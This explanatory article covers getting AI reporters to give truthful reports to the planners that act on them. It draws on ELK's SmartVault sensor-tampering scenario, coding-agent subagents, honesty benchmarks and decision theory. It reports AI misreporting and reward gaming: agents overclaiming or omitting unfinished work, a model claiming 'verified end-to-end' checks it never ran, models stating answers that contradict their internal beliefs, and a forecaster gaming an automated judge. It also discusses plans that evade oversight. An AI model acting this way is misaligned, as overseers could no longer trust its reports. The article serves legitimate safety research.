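# Eliciting truthful reports from AI systems for planners that act on them

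## Planners, reporters and the ways a report can fail

A planner chooses the next action in a task. It can be a person, an ordinary program or a language model, which is a neural network that has learned to produce text. Planners rarely have all the facts relevant to their choice, which may be in a locked room, in ten thousand lines of test output, or in the future. So the planner relies on a reporter, which is a component or a trained part of a model that gives the planner information about the world or about what someone has just done. If the report is wrong, the planner can choose the wrong action even when its reasoning is sound.

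Researchers took up the problem of getting good reports for two reasons. Some wanted language models to direct agents in visual environments, so they needed a way to put information about the environment into text. Others worried about AI systems that work out more about a situation than their overseers can, but whose training does not reward them for reporting what they find.

### The grid world and the vault

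The names of the roles come from *Collaborating with language models for embodied reasoning* (Dasgupta, Kaeser-Chen and colleagues at DeepMind, 2023), which split an agent into a Planner, an Actor and a Reporter. The Planner was a language model that gave the Actor orders. The Actor was a small agent that had learned, by trial and reward, to move around a two-dimensional grid and to pick up or examine objects when ordered. The Actor received an image of the nearby squares, but the Planner received only text and could not read the results of its orders. The Reporter therefore turned what the Actor saw and did into a sentence for the Planner.

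In one of Dasgupta and colleagues' tasks, every object has a hidden property, and the Planner gets a rule such as "if the red circle is good, pick up the blue square, otherwise pick up the green one". The Planner orders the Actor to examine the circle, and the Reporter relays the property that this reveals. The Planner then works out which square the rule selects and sends the Actor to fetch it. The Planner does all the reasoning, but if the Reporter swaps "good" and "bad", even a flawless Planner picks the wrong square every time. The researchers therefore required the Reporter's text to be both true and relevant, and then trained a Reporter by rewarding it when the whole system succeeded.

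*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, imagines a harder case. A SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI system does. A predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People rate forecast footage, and a model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches many action sequences and picks the one whose forecast footage this model rates highest.

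The search picks the plan *a* that maximises *V(f(a))*, where *f(a)* is the footage the predictor forecasts and *V* is the rating. The formula has no term for the diamond itself. One plan might keep the diamond safe while another lets a thief replace it with a convincing fake. If the predicted footage is the same for both, *V(f(a))* is also the same, and the search has no basis for preferring the first plan. If the second plan's footage looks slightly more reassuring, the search will choose that plan.

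Christiano and colleagues thought many independent sensors, such as extra cameras, were a good precaution, but they declined to rely on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan may get past any set of sensors, and whether one does is a matter of luck. They also thought it dangerous and unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

Their alternative is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" To forecast that the camera will keep showing a diamond after someone has tampered with the camera, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in that computation, even though the information never reaches its original output. The rating becomes *V(f(a), r(a))*, where *r(a)* is the reporter's answer, and an evaluator can reject any plan for which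 the answer is "no" without understanding how the theft would have worked.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training such a reporter to give the predictor's own answer. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A reporter might learn that mapping (a direct translator), or it might learn to answer as a person would after seeing the same footage (a human simulator). The two give identical answers wherever people judge correctly.

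The grid-world report is much easier to check than the vault report. It describes something that has already happened, so anyone can check it by looking at the screen. The vault report describes the result of a plan that nobody has carried out yet, and if the fake is good enough, people watching the camera won't be able to check the report even afterwards.

### Coding agents that read their subagents' summaries

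The same division now exists in commercial software. In Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, the main agent can give a task to a subagent, a separate instance with its own conversation. By default the subagent starts fresh, and the main agent passes it only the text of the request. The subagent may then search dozens of files and run commands, but only its final message goes back to the main agent, which may summarise that message again for the user.

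The loss of detail is deliberate. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a page in the documentation for its agent Codex, warns that test logs, error traces and other intermediate output can make a long conversation less reliable. Delegating the work keeps that output, and the evidence it contains, out of the planner's conversation.

In the grid world's terms, the main agent is the planner, and the subagent is both actor and reporter. The subagent therefore writes the only account of its work that the main agent normally reads. The user is a second planner one level up, who receives the main agent's report on the subagent's report. Some of the reporting does not depend on the subagent's own words, however. When a subagent reaches its turn limit, Claude Code marks the result as partial, so the main agent learns that the run is unfinished whatever the final message contains. Claude Code also keeps the subagent's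 full transcript in a separate file, whereas no equivalent record exists for the SmartVault's future.

### Truthful, honest and relevant

A report is truthful if it matches the facts. It is honest if it matches what the reporting system rates as most likely. It is relevant if its content could change which action the planner should choose.

People often confuse honesty with accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures them separately. If *T* is the truth, *B* is the system's belief and *S* is its statement, then a report is truthful when *S = T* and honest when *S = B*, and the system is accurate when *B = T*. An honest report from an accurate system is always true, but a true report can also come from a system that is neither honest nor accurate. For example, a system that believes the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question and contradicts its own belief states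 the truth.

Researchers can test what a model believes without deciding whether machines have beliefs in the human sense. Ren and colleagues inferred belief from behaviour. They asked each model about a fact three times in neutral terms, added two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters, and recorded no belief where the answers disagreed. They then compared the belief with what the model said when pressured to say something else. Across 27 models of the time, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60), so a reporter that knows more is not necessarily more honest. For the SmartVault, Christiano and colleagues used a different sign of knowledge: if a predictor correctly forecasts the visible consequences of an event while its reporter denies the event, the predictor most likely knows that the event will occur.

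An honest report can be false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked an agent to repair a database with missing tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because every block of database commands began with a comment and the agent's code discarded any block that did. The agent discovered this only when it looked again after the user complained, so its first report was probably honest. Yang and colleagues still class the claim as unfaithful because they judge a claim by whether the agent's records support it, not by what the agent believed.

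A report can also be true and mislead by omission. Suppose a planner asks for a security review of forty files. The agent opens twenty-five, finds two real flaws and describes them correctly. Every sentence in its report is true, but the planner then treats the fifteen unread files as safe. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested agents on similar file reviews. In an omission, the agent doesn't mention the gap; in an admission, it discloses the gap; and in an overclaim, it reports work that its own record shows it did not do. They count both omissions and overclaims as misleading. The MASK benchmark would miss the omission, because Ren and colleagues restricted it to false statements.

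A report can also be true but useless. The grid-world Planner may receive the message "I have moved up and right" when its decision depends on whether an object is good. The same message would matter a great deal to a planner whose job was steering, so nobody can judge a report's relevance without knowing what decision it is for.

### Why reports go wrong

A bad report does not show on its face what caused it, and the causes call for different repairs.

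A report can be wrong because the system doesn't know the answer. A human operating the SmartVault might think of a trick that fools the predictor as well as everyone else, and then even an honest reporter gives the wrong answer. Better elicitation techniques can't fix this, because the system doesn't have the knowledge they are meant to elicit. The useful responses are to gather more evidence, reward reporters for stating how sure they are, and work out how much error the decision can tolerate.

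A report can also leave something out because nobody asked for it. Before anyone adds a reporter, the SmartVault's predictor outputs only footage because that is what its builders asked for, not because it is hiding anything. Similarly, a main agent that asks a subagent whether the tests pass has not asked whether any tests were missing. Better questions help, and so does a reward for telling the planner what it needs. But asking is not always enough. Smyth and colleagues asked their agents to report how they had scoped the review, and many still left out the gaps.

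Sometimes the system has the evidence, or could easily get it, and misreads it. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes one case (a system card is the document in which a developer publishes its tests of a model). A user asked the model to monitor a software release, and it reported no sign of errors. It had searched for only one error name, which had a count of zero, while 77,000 errors accumulated under other names. Later in the same session, it blamed the release for an unrelated alert based on a subagent's report, even though that report put the alert about four minutes before the change went live. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions preliminary measurements suggesting that this model can also relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Comparing the report with the logs, timestamps and files is an effective remedy for errors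 of this kind.

A report can also fail because the system has learned to produce whatever scores well, and this is harder to fix. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learning to forecast the output of software tools started inserting assurances of success into its forecasts. Its scores from an automated judge rose, but its accuracy did not. The human simulator in the SmartVault thought experiment fails in the same way, with human approval as the score.

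Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations of how this could happen to coding agents, though they tested neither. The grader may be unable to tell finished work from a convincing description of it, and so reward both. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the agent always did what it reported, in which case training never separated doing the work from claiming it, and the difference shows up only when the work becomes long or tedious. Developers need graders that inspect the record if the first explanation is right, and harder tasks if the second is, so that an agent will sometimes fall short and can earn reward for admitting it. For reporters like the one in SmartVault, researchers have proposed training on questions that an onlooker would get wrong but whose true answers the trainers know, and penalties meant to be larger for imitating a human than for translating the predictor.

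Finally, the system may conceal an answer, representing it internally but giving a different one. When Anthropic inspected more than a million of Opus 5's training transcripts, it found what it called a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of, or gave a different answer from the one it had settled on internally. Anthropic also translated the model's internal activations into text and found that, when an early version invented facts, the activations represented the content as a fabrication. The analysts worked mostly on transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so the finding establishes that this happens but not how often. A system may also conceal an answer because it was instructed to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is more likely than its recent predecessors to assert things it knows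 to be false when an operator asks it to and it judges the harm to be low.

A model can produce misleading reports without a secret plan. Studies of scheming usually give a model a goal to protect or a misdeed to hide, but Smyth and colleagues gave their agents neither, and the agents still produced misleading reports. When a model is concealing something, asking it the same question again is a weak remedy. Better candidates are probes (small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations), training that rewards a model for admitting what it did, and checks that do not rely on the reporter.

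The causes can be very hard to tell apart in practice. The Mythos 5 system card describes another case, in which the model edited a revenue-reporting workflow, ran several checks that never executed it, and told the user that the result was "verified end-to-end". The workflow failed as soon as the user ran it. The model may have mistaken partial checks for a full test, training may have rewarded phrases like that one, or the model may have represented the difference and left it out of the report. A developer who wants to repair the reporter needs to know which of these happened, but the user only needed to know that the record contained no run of the workflow.

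## Working out how accurate a report must be for a decision

No reporter is right every time, so anyone who builds one has to decide how many errors are acceptable. This limit depends on the decision the report is for and on how many plans the planner checks with the reporter before picking one. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to work out the limit.

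Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, described the method in a 1966 paper, "Information Value Theory", which he and James Matheson reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). A report is worth the average payoff to a planner that reads it and then picks the best action, minus the average payoff to a planner that has to choose without it:

*value of report = Σᵣ P(r) · maxₐ E[u(a) | r] − maxₐ E[u(a)]*

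Here *u(a)* is the payoff from action *a*, *r* is one of the answers the report could give, *P(r)* is the probability of that answer, and *E* is an average over everything the planner doesn't know.

Howard started with a clairvoyant who reveals an uncertain quantity perfectly. No real source can be worth more than the clairvoyant, so the clairvoyant's value is an upper limit on what to pay for a report. Howard added that the method also covers imperfect sources, whether their errors come from chance or from the source's "incompetence or mendacity". A planner deciding whether to act on a single report can therefore count errors from ignorance, carelessness and concealment in the same error rate.

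### Ship or hold

Suppose a planner must either ship some software or hold it back. The chance of a serious defect is 0.2. Shipping sound code earns 10, shipping defective code loses 90, and holding earns 0. Without a report, shipping is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10 on average, so the planner holds. A perfectly accurate report would let the planner ship only sound code and earn 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, so no report on this software can be worth more than 8.

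Suppose the planner has a reporter that always describes sound code as clean, but also describes a share *f* of defective code as clean (the false-clean rate). If the planner ships on a clean report and holds otherwise, it still earns 8 from the sound code, and it loses 0.2 × 90 × *f* = 18*f* on the defective code it ships. Its average payoff is 8 − 18*f*, which is above zero only if *f* is below 8/18, or about 0.444.

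| False-clean rate *f* | Chance of a defect after a clean report | Average payoff from shipping on "clean" | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 2.4% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.3 | 7.0% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.444 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | −1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 13.0% | −2.8 | 0 |

A reporter that misses four defects in ten is still useful here. Shipping breaks even when the chance of a defect is 10%, and the planner starts at 20%, so a report that the code is sound only has to halve the risk. For any planner that would otherwise hold, the limit on *f*, the share of defects the reporter misses, is (1 − *d*)*G* / *dL*, where *d* is the chance of a defect before the report, *G* is the gain from shipping sound code and *L* is the loss from shipping defective code. Doubling the loss from 90 to 180 would halve the limit from 0.444 to 0.222.

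The last column applies to a planner that knows *f* and ignores the report when *f* is too high. Suppose instead that the planner believes *f* is 0.1 when it is 0.5. It expects to earn 620 over 100 releases, but it ships 80 sound releases and 10 defective ones, earning 800 and losing 900. It ends up 100 worse off than it would have been without a reporter, and 720 short of what it expected.

The planner may not notice the problem from the reports alone. It expected 82 clean reports in 100 and gets about 90, but it would also get about 90 if *f* really were 0.1 and the code had improved. To find the mistake, someone has to check what happened to the releases that the reporter called clean.

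These averages suit a planner that ships often and can absorb a loss of 90. For planners that care about risk, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two other measures, the average gain in utility from the information and the most the planner should pay for it. The article advises against using the gain in utility to compare information across decisions when attitudes to risk matter.

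### False alarms, and which reporter is better

Real reporters also raise false alarms. If the reporter calls sound code clean a share *s* of the time, shipping on "clean" earns 8*s* − 18*f*, so the decision depends on the ratio of *s* to *f*. The odds that the code is sound start at 4 to 1, and a clean report multiplies them by *s/f*. Shipping is worthwhile when the odds are better than 9 to 1, so *s/f* has to exceed 2.25. *Simple methods for evaluating and comparing binary experiments* (Weber, 2009) also describes two-answer sources by likelihood ratios, because a single ratio is enough to update on the answer the planner received.

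Choosing between two reporters can be harder because the better one can depend on the payoffs. Suppose a lenient reporter passes all sound code and 30% of defective code, while a strict one passes 70% of sound code and only 5% of defective code. With the original payoffs, the lenient reporter is worth 2.6 and the strict one 4.7. If shipping a defect loses only 20, then without a report the planner would ship and earn 4 on average. The lenient reporter raises this to 6.8 and the strict one to 5.4, so the lenient reporter is now better.

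The statistician David Blackwell proved that source A is at least as useful as source B to every planner, whatever the decision, exactly when someone could produce B's answers by adding noise to A's, without looking at the world again. Economists call this garbling. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) shows that when there are only two possible states, such as sound and defective, the two error rates are enough to make the comparison. Neither the lenient nor the strict reporter is a garbled version of the other, so which is better depends on the payoffs.

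Blackwell's theorem also applies to chains of agents. If a main agent rewrites a subagent's summary without checking anything else, the rewrite can be no more informative than the original. However, the theorem assumes that the planner can make full use of whatever it receives. A language model that has trouble following a long log may well do better with a short summary, even though the summary contains less information.

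### Which questions are worth asking

Under this formula, a report is relevant to a decision only if at least one possible answer would change the planner's action. If the same action is best after every answer, the planner gets the same average payoff with or without the report, so the report is worth nothing.

A report can therefore be informative without changing the planner's decision. At a false-clean rate of 0.6, a clean report lowers the chance of a defect from 20% to 13%. That is still above the 10% at which shipping breaks even, so the planner holds whether the report is clean or warns of a defect. If a defect cost only 20, the planner would ship by default and hold after a warning, so the same report would be worth 1.6.

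The formula can also rank questions. Suppose the planner could ask "Do the existing tests pass?" or "Does the program run correctly on a copy of last week's real traffic?" Sound code passes both checks. Half of defective code passes the tests, and a fifth passes the traffic check. The tests question is worth nothing, because at *f* = 0.5 the planner would hold whatever the answer. The traffic question is worth 8 − 18 × 0.2 = 4.4.

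Asking about the tests is worth nothing alone, but it can be worth something to a planner that also asks about the traffic. If the two checks miss defects independently, only 10% of defective code passes both, and the two answers together are worth 6.2, which is 1.8 more than the traffic answer alone. If the tests missed every defect that the traffic missed, asking about the tests would add nothing.

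Howard found the same thing in a bidding problem. A company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid. Its costs are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and the rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own costs would add 1/96 to that profit, while learning the rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid is only twice as uncertain but 27 times as valuable to know, because knowing it lets the company improve its own bid far more. Learning both would add 29/96, slightly more than the two separate values combined.

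In a second paper, from 1967, Howard looked at how much the value of an answer varies from case to case. A true answer that is worth having on average can still lead to a worse result in a particular case. Even perfect knowledge of the rival's bid leaves the company worse off one time in sixteen, because it then goes after some contracts that turn out to cost more than they pay.

### Searching through many plans

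The software had an 80% chance of being sound before anyone reported on it. A planner that searches through plans nobody has vetted, as the SmartVault's does, may face much worse odds. Suppose it considers 1,000 candidate plans, of which 10 are safe, and its reporter passes 99% of safe plans and 5% of unsafe ones. On average, the reporter passes 9.9 safe plans and 49.5 unsafe ones, so only one in six of the plans it passes is safe. If the same reporter checked the software, it would be right about 98.8% of the code it passed.

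With payoffs of 10 and −90, the planner needs a passed plan to be safe at least 90% of the time. If *x* is the share of unsafe plans that the reporter passes, then 9.9 / (9.9 + 990*x*) must be at least 0.9, so *x* can be at most about 0.11%. The reporter has to pass 45 times fewer unsafe plans than it does now. Passing more of the safe plans would hardly help, since the reporter already passes nearly all of them.

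It is also hard to establish that a reporter is this accurate. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.11% of unsafe plans, a tester would have to show it about 2,700 unsafe plans, drawn independently from those the planner considers, and see it catch every one.

All of this assumes that the planner picks at random among the plans that pass. A planner that looks for the best report will often have the reporter score every plan and choose the one with the highest score instead. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who chooses this way should expect the result to be worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average), because the highest estimate is likely to be one where the error happened to be favourable.

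Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let *V* be the estimated value of an option and *μ* its true value. Let *i\** be the option with the highest estimate and *i′* the option that is truly best. Then

*V(i\*) − μ(i\*) ≥ V(i\*) − μ(i′) ≥ V(i′) − μ(i′)*

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than *i′*, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than *i\**. The estimates are unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the planner's disappointment, must therefore average at least zero.

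In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, all the options are equally good and the estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors. The estimate for the option that looks best is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. The overestimate is smaller when one option really is better, but a simulation mistake made Smith and Winkler's original figures for that case too low. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, their 2007 correction raised the average overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54.

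Errors that the options share do less harm. If every plan's score depends on the same guess about the weather, a bad guess moves all the scores together and doesn't favour any one of them.

Andrew Gelman, in a post called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), points out that the option with the highest estimate may still be the best bet, even if the planner overestimates what it will get. But the overestimates can accumulate. A planner that makes ten choices in a row, each among three equally good options, and adds up the winning estimates will overrate the whole plan by about 8.5 standard deviations of a single estimate. That could easily lead it to go ahead with a plan when it should have held off.

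A planner can choose the wrong option when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* described ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, and that label is exact. The labels on the other nine can be off by up to 19 either way, and the highest of them is 60. Those nine boxes hold 45 coins each, so anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

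A planner that searches for good reports has the same problem when the reporter's worst errors are on unsafe plans. Suppose the reporter improves until it passes only 0.1% of unsafe plans, which is inside the 0.11% limit. A plan picked at random from those that pass is now safe about 91% of the time. But suppose the reporter gives the few unsafe plans it passes higher scores than any safe plan. Among 990 unsafe plans, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes, and the planner will then pick an unsafe plan. Searching more plans with the same reporter makes this more likely. If the planner searches 10,000 plans with the same mix, it is almost certain to pick an unsafe one.

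This depends on how the reporter's errors are distributed. If the scores of safe and unsafe plans formed two bell curves of equal width, placed to give the original pass rates of 99% for safe plans and 5% for unsafe ones, the highest-scoring plan would nearly always be safe. So a builder needs to know how many unsafe plans a reporter passes, which ones they are, and how high it scores them.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what the planner expected beforehand. Suppose plans are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. One plan is estimated at 2, with a typical error of 0.5, and another at 3, with a typical error of 2. Bayes' rule shrinks the first estimate to 1.6 and the second to 0.6, so the plan with the lower original estimate is the better choice.

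As Ben-Haim says, it is difficult to know where to get the probabilities. A planner could protect itself from plans that fool its reporter if it knew that suspiciously perfect scores come from unsafe plans, but it probably would not know this.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately left this problem out of their work on eliciting latent knowledge. They list milder forms of optimisation and "Goodharting", a measure's tendency to become unreliable once someone optimises for it, among the topics they were not working on. They want a reporter that never gives an answer the system unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. Such a reporter would be honest, but it would still pass any unsafe plan that the predictor wrongly predicted to be safe.

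### When the planner knows more than the predictor

People disagreed about whether this kind of honesty is enough. *Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes plans that could get past even a perfect direct translator.

In one of them, the vault's AI tampers with every sensor and feeds in the readings an untouched vault would have produced. The tampering never ends, so the real diamond's position no longer affects what the predictor has to forecast. A "lazy" predictor could stop tracking the real diamond and use the same part of its model for the diamond in the fake footage. An honest reporter asked whether the diamond is in the vault would then look up the only diamond in the model and answer yes, even if a thief had taken the real one.

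The owner could instead ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. The predictor has to represent the tampering, or it couldn't safely stop tracking the diamond. But a different plan might build a second AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can predict that the footage will look normal afterwards, but not what the second AI will do, much as a chess player can expect to lose to Magnus Carlsen without predicting his moves. The predictor may then have no representation of any tampering. To catch this plan, the owner would have to ask whether it creates an AI that could tamper with the sensors.

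The worry is that the owner could keep needing a new question for each new kind of plan, and would have to think of each one in advance. The post argues that a person can ask a plain question about a physical object, get an honest answer, and still be wrong about where the object is. It doesn't claim that lazy predictors are likely, and each of its examples has some question that would expose the plan.

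One commenter replied that the guarantee had only ever covered what the AI knows, and that an AI that doesn't know the diamond is gone can't use that knowledge against anyone. The commenter also asked how the second AI came to be built and why the first AI hadn't applied safety techniques to its construction. The post's author answered that the predictor and the planner may be separate systems, so the planner could be carrying out a scheme that the predictor doesn't know about.

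The reader then described a different design, a single network that shares most of its computation but has small separate parts for predicting, planning and reporting. The reporter could also receive the planner's internal activations directly, which would give it access to all the planner's information. The author agreed that the examples wouldn't really apply to such a system. On this view, the post shows that eliciting latent knowledge is hard when nobody has access to the planner, and the author noted that Christiano and colleagues had never listed such access as a requirement.

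Another exchange was about why a planner would favour secretly bad plans if it only picks plans that the reporter approves. The reply was that a planner that invents a plan knows how and why it did so, while the predictor sees only the result. Similarly, a writer can easily plagiarise, but it is hard for a reader to spot this from the text alone.

This reply is weaker against the SmartVault as Christiano and colleagues describe it, because a mechanical search through action sequences needn't have any information that the predictor lacks. But the search can still select plans that the predictor gets wrong, for the same reason that the highest label was on one of the noisy boxes. A planner that does have extra information makes this worse, because it can look for such plans deliberately instead of just coming across them.

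In the ship-or-hold example, suppose a coding agent plans the changes and a separate model predicts their effects. If the predictor misses half of the serious defects, even a perfectly honest reporter has a false-clean rate of 0.5, and the planner would do better to ignore its reports.

AI safety researchers call the more general problem informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an overseer that rewards an agent for its actions. The agent has reason to do its best only if the reward is a good estimate of the action's real value, given everything the agent knows. That is hard to arrange even when the overseer is smarter, because the agent may know something about its own action that the overseer doesn't.

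One remedy in *Informed oversight* is to let the overseer see the agent's thought processes as well as its action, but then the overseer needs some understanding of how the agent thinks. Another, which Paul Christiano raised, is to have the agent explain its action and to reward it for how informative the explanation is, on top of the overseer's rating. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, objects that this fails when a good explanation would lower the rating. For example, if admitting a flaw lowers the agent's rating by 5 points and earns it 2 points for being informative, the agent gets more reward by not admitting it.

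### Whether narrow answers are enough to score plans

Even if a reporter has access to everything the planner knows, someone has to decide what to ask it. Christiano and colleagues want "narrow" answers, to questions that people already understand and that anyone who knew what had happened could answer without ambiguity. They argue that the planner may not need an answer to the obvious question, "How good are the consequences of this plan?" That question requires the reporter to make moral judgements, and for plans that reach far into the future it may involve ideas nobody has thought of yet.

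Most of these questions are about why things look the way they do. If a camera shows people living normal lives, the ordinary explanation is that the people are fine and the camera works. But the camera could be pointing at a video, or the people could be actors. The reporter only has to avoid giving the ordinary explanation when it is false. It doesn't have to explain how the scene was faked. For example, if someone secretly swaps a chair for an identical one, it is false to say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it, however one defines "the same chair".

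A question about causes could stop some of the regress in *Is ELK enough?*, because it covers many kinds of tampering without the owner having to name each one. It would catch the lazy predictor, which has to represent the fact that the footage no longer comes from the room. It might miss the plan with the second AI if the predictor never computed where the footage would come from.

Christiano and colleagues propose a chain of delegation to turn narrow answers into a score for plans. The owner compares possible versions of themselves a day from now, one for each plan the AI is considering, and uses the reporter to find out what happened to each. If one version missed a meal and the other ate, the owner prefers to delegate to the one who ate. The AI then predicts which later person that version would delegate to, and so on for many steps. The last person in the chain, who should understand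 much more than the owner does today, judges the original plan. This way, nobody has to answer a question about the distant future before they can understand it.

The proposal depends on some large assumptions. Keeping people safe and fairly happy has to be easy enough that an AI can do it while also gaining influence and keeping options open for them. People have to accept that AI systems will mostly wait for future humans to work out what is good. The AI and the people in the chain have to be able to reason at a basic level about the situation. Christiano and colleagues also doubt whether an AI can reasonably answer all the conditional questions the scheme requires, such as what a person would say next week if the AI did one thing now and another later. They offer the scheme as a sketch of why narrow answers might be enough, and don't claim it is precise or even desirable as it stands.

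Manipulation is a particular problem because people can tell whether they have eaten, but not always whether a clever conversation has talked them into something they would otherwise reject. Narrow questions don't reliably reveal manipulation, because the reporter may treat a scheme as chance if it works for reasons people can't understand. Small mistakes could also build up along the chain. If each step had a 1% chance of going wrong, only about 37% of chains would get through 100 steps intact. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk as essentially unavoidable, since people's choices today already shape who they will be tomorrow.

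A narrow question such as "Did this person eat?" is far easier for the reporter to answer than "Is this a good future?", but a search requires the same accuracy for both. A planner that compares thousands of futures will still find the few in which the reporter wrongly answers yes.

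## Rewarding a reporter for useful and accurate reports

One way for a developer to get a good reporter is to reward it during training when the planner succeeds, or when the reporter's forecasts come true. Both methods work in simple settings, but under some conditions the reporter learns to mislead.

### The grid-world experiments

Dasgupta and colleagues first tested their Planner with a Reporter that they had programmed to be accurate. The 11-by-11 grid held four objects. The Planner was a version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, with either 7 billion or 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers put five worked examples in its prompt instead of training it on the game, and they added each of the Reporter's messages to the transcript.

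In the task where one object's secret property decides which of two others to fetch, the 70B Planner worked out the right object 96% of the time when it had all the information. The 7B Planner did so 58% of the time, little better than guessing. The researchers also trained the Actor on the whole task without a Planner. After about 140 million frames of play, it succeeded about a third of the time, because it never learned to examine the deciding object first. They expected a better-designed agent to do better.

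In a second task, the Planner had to find the one good object among the four. One transcript shows why a reporter should describe what happened instead of repeating the order. The Planner told the Actor to examine a red object, the Actor examined a pink one by mistake, and the Reporter said that the pink one was bad. After ruling out the others, the Planner went back to the red object and found it was the good one. If the Reporter had said that the red object was bad, the Planner would have ruled out the good object.

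The researchers then had the Reporter give irrelevant reports, such as "I have moved left", 20% of the time. Performance fell, though not dramatically, and it fell more for the 7B Planner. Without having been shown examples of either strategy, the 70B Planner sometimes repeated an order until the relevant report arrived, and sometimes cycled through orders to examine each object until a report identified a good one. When the researchers added examples of repeating to the prompt, the 70B Planner did as well as it had without the irrelevant reports, while the 7B Planner recovered only partly. Each repeated order requires another query to a large model, so a reporter that leaves out irrelevant events still saves computation.

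In the last experiment, the researchers trained a Reporter from scratch. The Planner needed information on whether an object was close to a wall, which only the images showed. The Reporter received the same images as the Actor and chose between two ready-made sentences, one for "close" and one for "far". It started with no mapping from images to sentences, and its only feedback was the reward at the end of the episode, which depended on whether the Actor picked up the right object. Training converged after 500 frames, compared with about 100,000 for the Actor, but each episode was slow because it required several queries to the Planner.

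So a reporter can learn to be truthful without anyone labelling its reports true or false. But this was a very easy case. Both sentences were about the fact the Planner needed, so the Reporter could not be irrelevant and only had to learn which sentence was true.

Learning to write free text from rewards is harder. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) describes an attempt to reward a language model for communicating successfully in a summarisation game. The model started from random settings and went through several rounds of ordinary next-word training before the rewards began. The reward did not rise in any of four runs, and the output soon became nonsense. Dasgupta and colleagues had suggested starting from a pretrained model and using rewards only to tune how it communicates.

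Other researchers give the reporter examples to copy. In *Embodied Navigation with Auxiliary Task of Action Description Prediction* (2025), an agent learns both to navigate and to describe its actions. Its training minimises *L*ᴿᴸ + *λL*ᶜᴱ, where the first term measures how badly it navigates, the second measures how far its descriptions are from those of another model, and *λ* sets the weight of the second term. During training, the other model is also given what happens next, which makes the actions easier to describe. The agent gets feedback on every description, but it learns to match the other model's descriptions, including any mistakes in them.

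Developers can also state in the instructions what makes a good report. *Tiresias* (2026), a benchmark for language-guided planning, defines three styles for describing a robot's actions. All three forbid describing an action as successful without enough evidence, and the shortest style calls for words such as "attempt" or "not confirmed" in such cases.

### Why rewarding success can produce true reports

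Dasgupta and colleagues' reward produced true reports without measuring truth directly, because the Planner already understood English and the researchers left it unchanged. When the Planner read that the object was close to the wall, it chose the object that the rule assigned to that case, so the Reporter did best by picking the true sentence. If the Planner and Reporter had learned together from scratch, they could have settled on a code in which "close" meant "far". The system would have worked just as well, but its messages would have misled anyone reading them.

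The planner also has to act correctly on reports more often than not. Suppose it does so with probability *c*, and otherwise picks the other object. A reporter that always tells the truth then succeeds with probability *c*, and one that always lies succeeds with probability 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.96, as for the 70B Planner, telling the truth earns 0.92 more reward per episode than lying. If *c* is 0.58, the difference is only 0.16, which gives the reporter a much weaker signal to learn from. If *c* is below 0.5, lying earns more reward than telling the truth.

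A reporter can also learn to give false reports that compensate for a generally competent planner's mistakes. Suppose the planner in the ship-or-hold example uses a loss of 20 for shipping a defect, when the real loss is 90, so it ships whenever the chance of a defect is below a third. If the true chance is 20% and the reporter reports it, the planner ships and loses 10 on average. If the reporter reports 50%, the planner holds and loses nothing. A reporter trained on the real payoffs could therefore learn to report 50%. That helps this planner, but it would mislead anyone who used the figure for something else, such as deciding how many engineers to assign to repairs.

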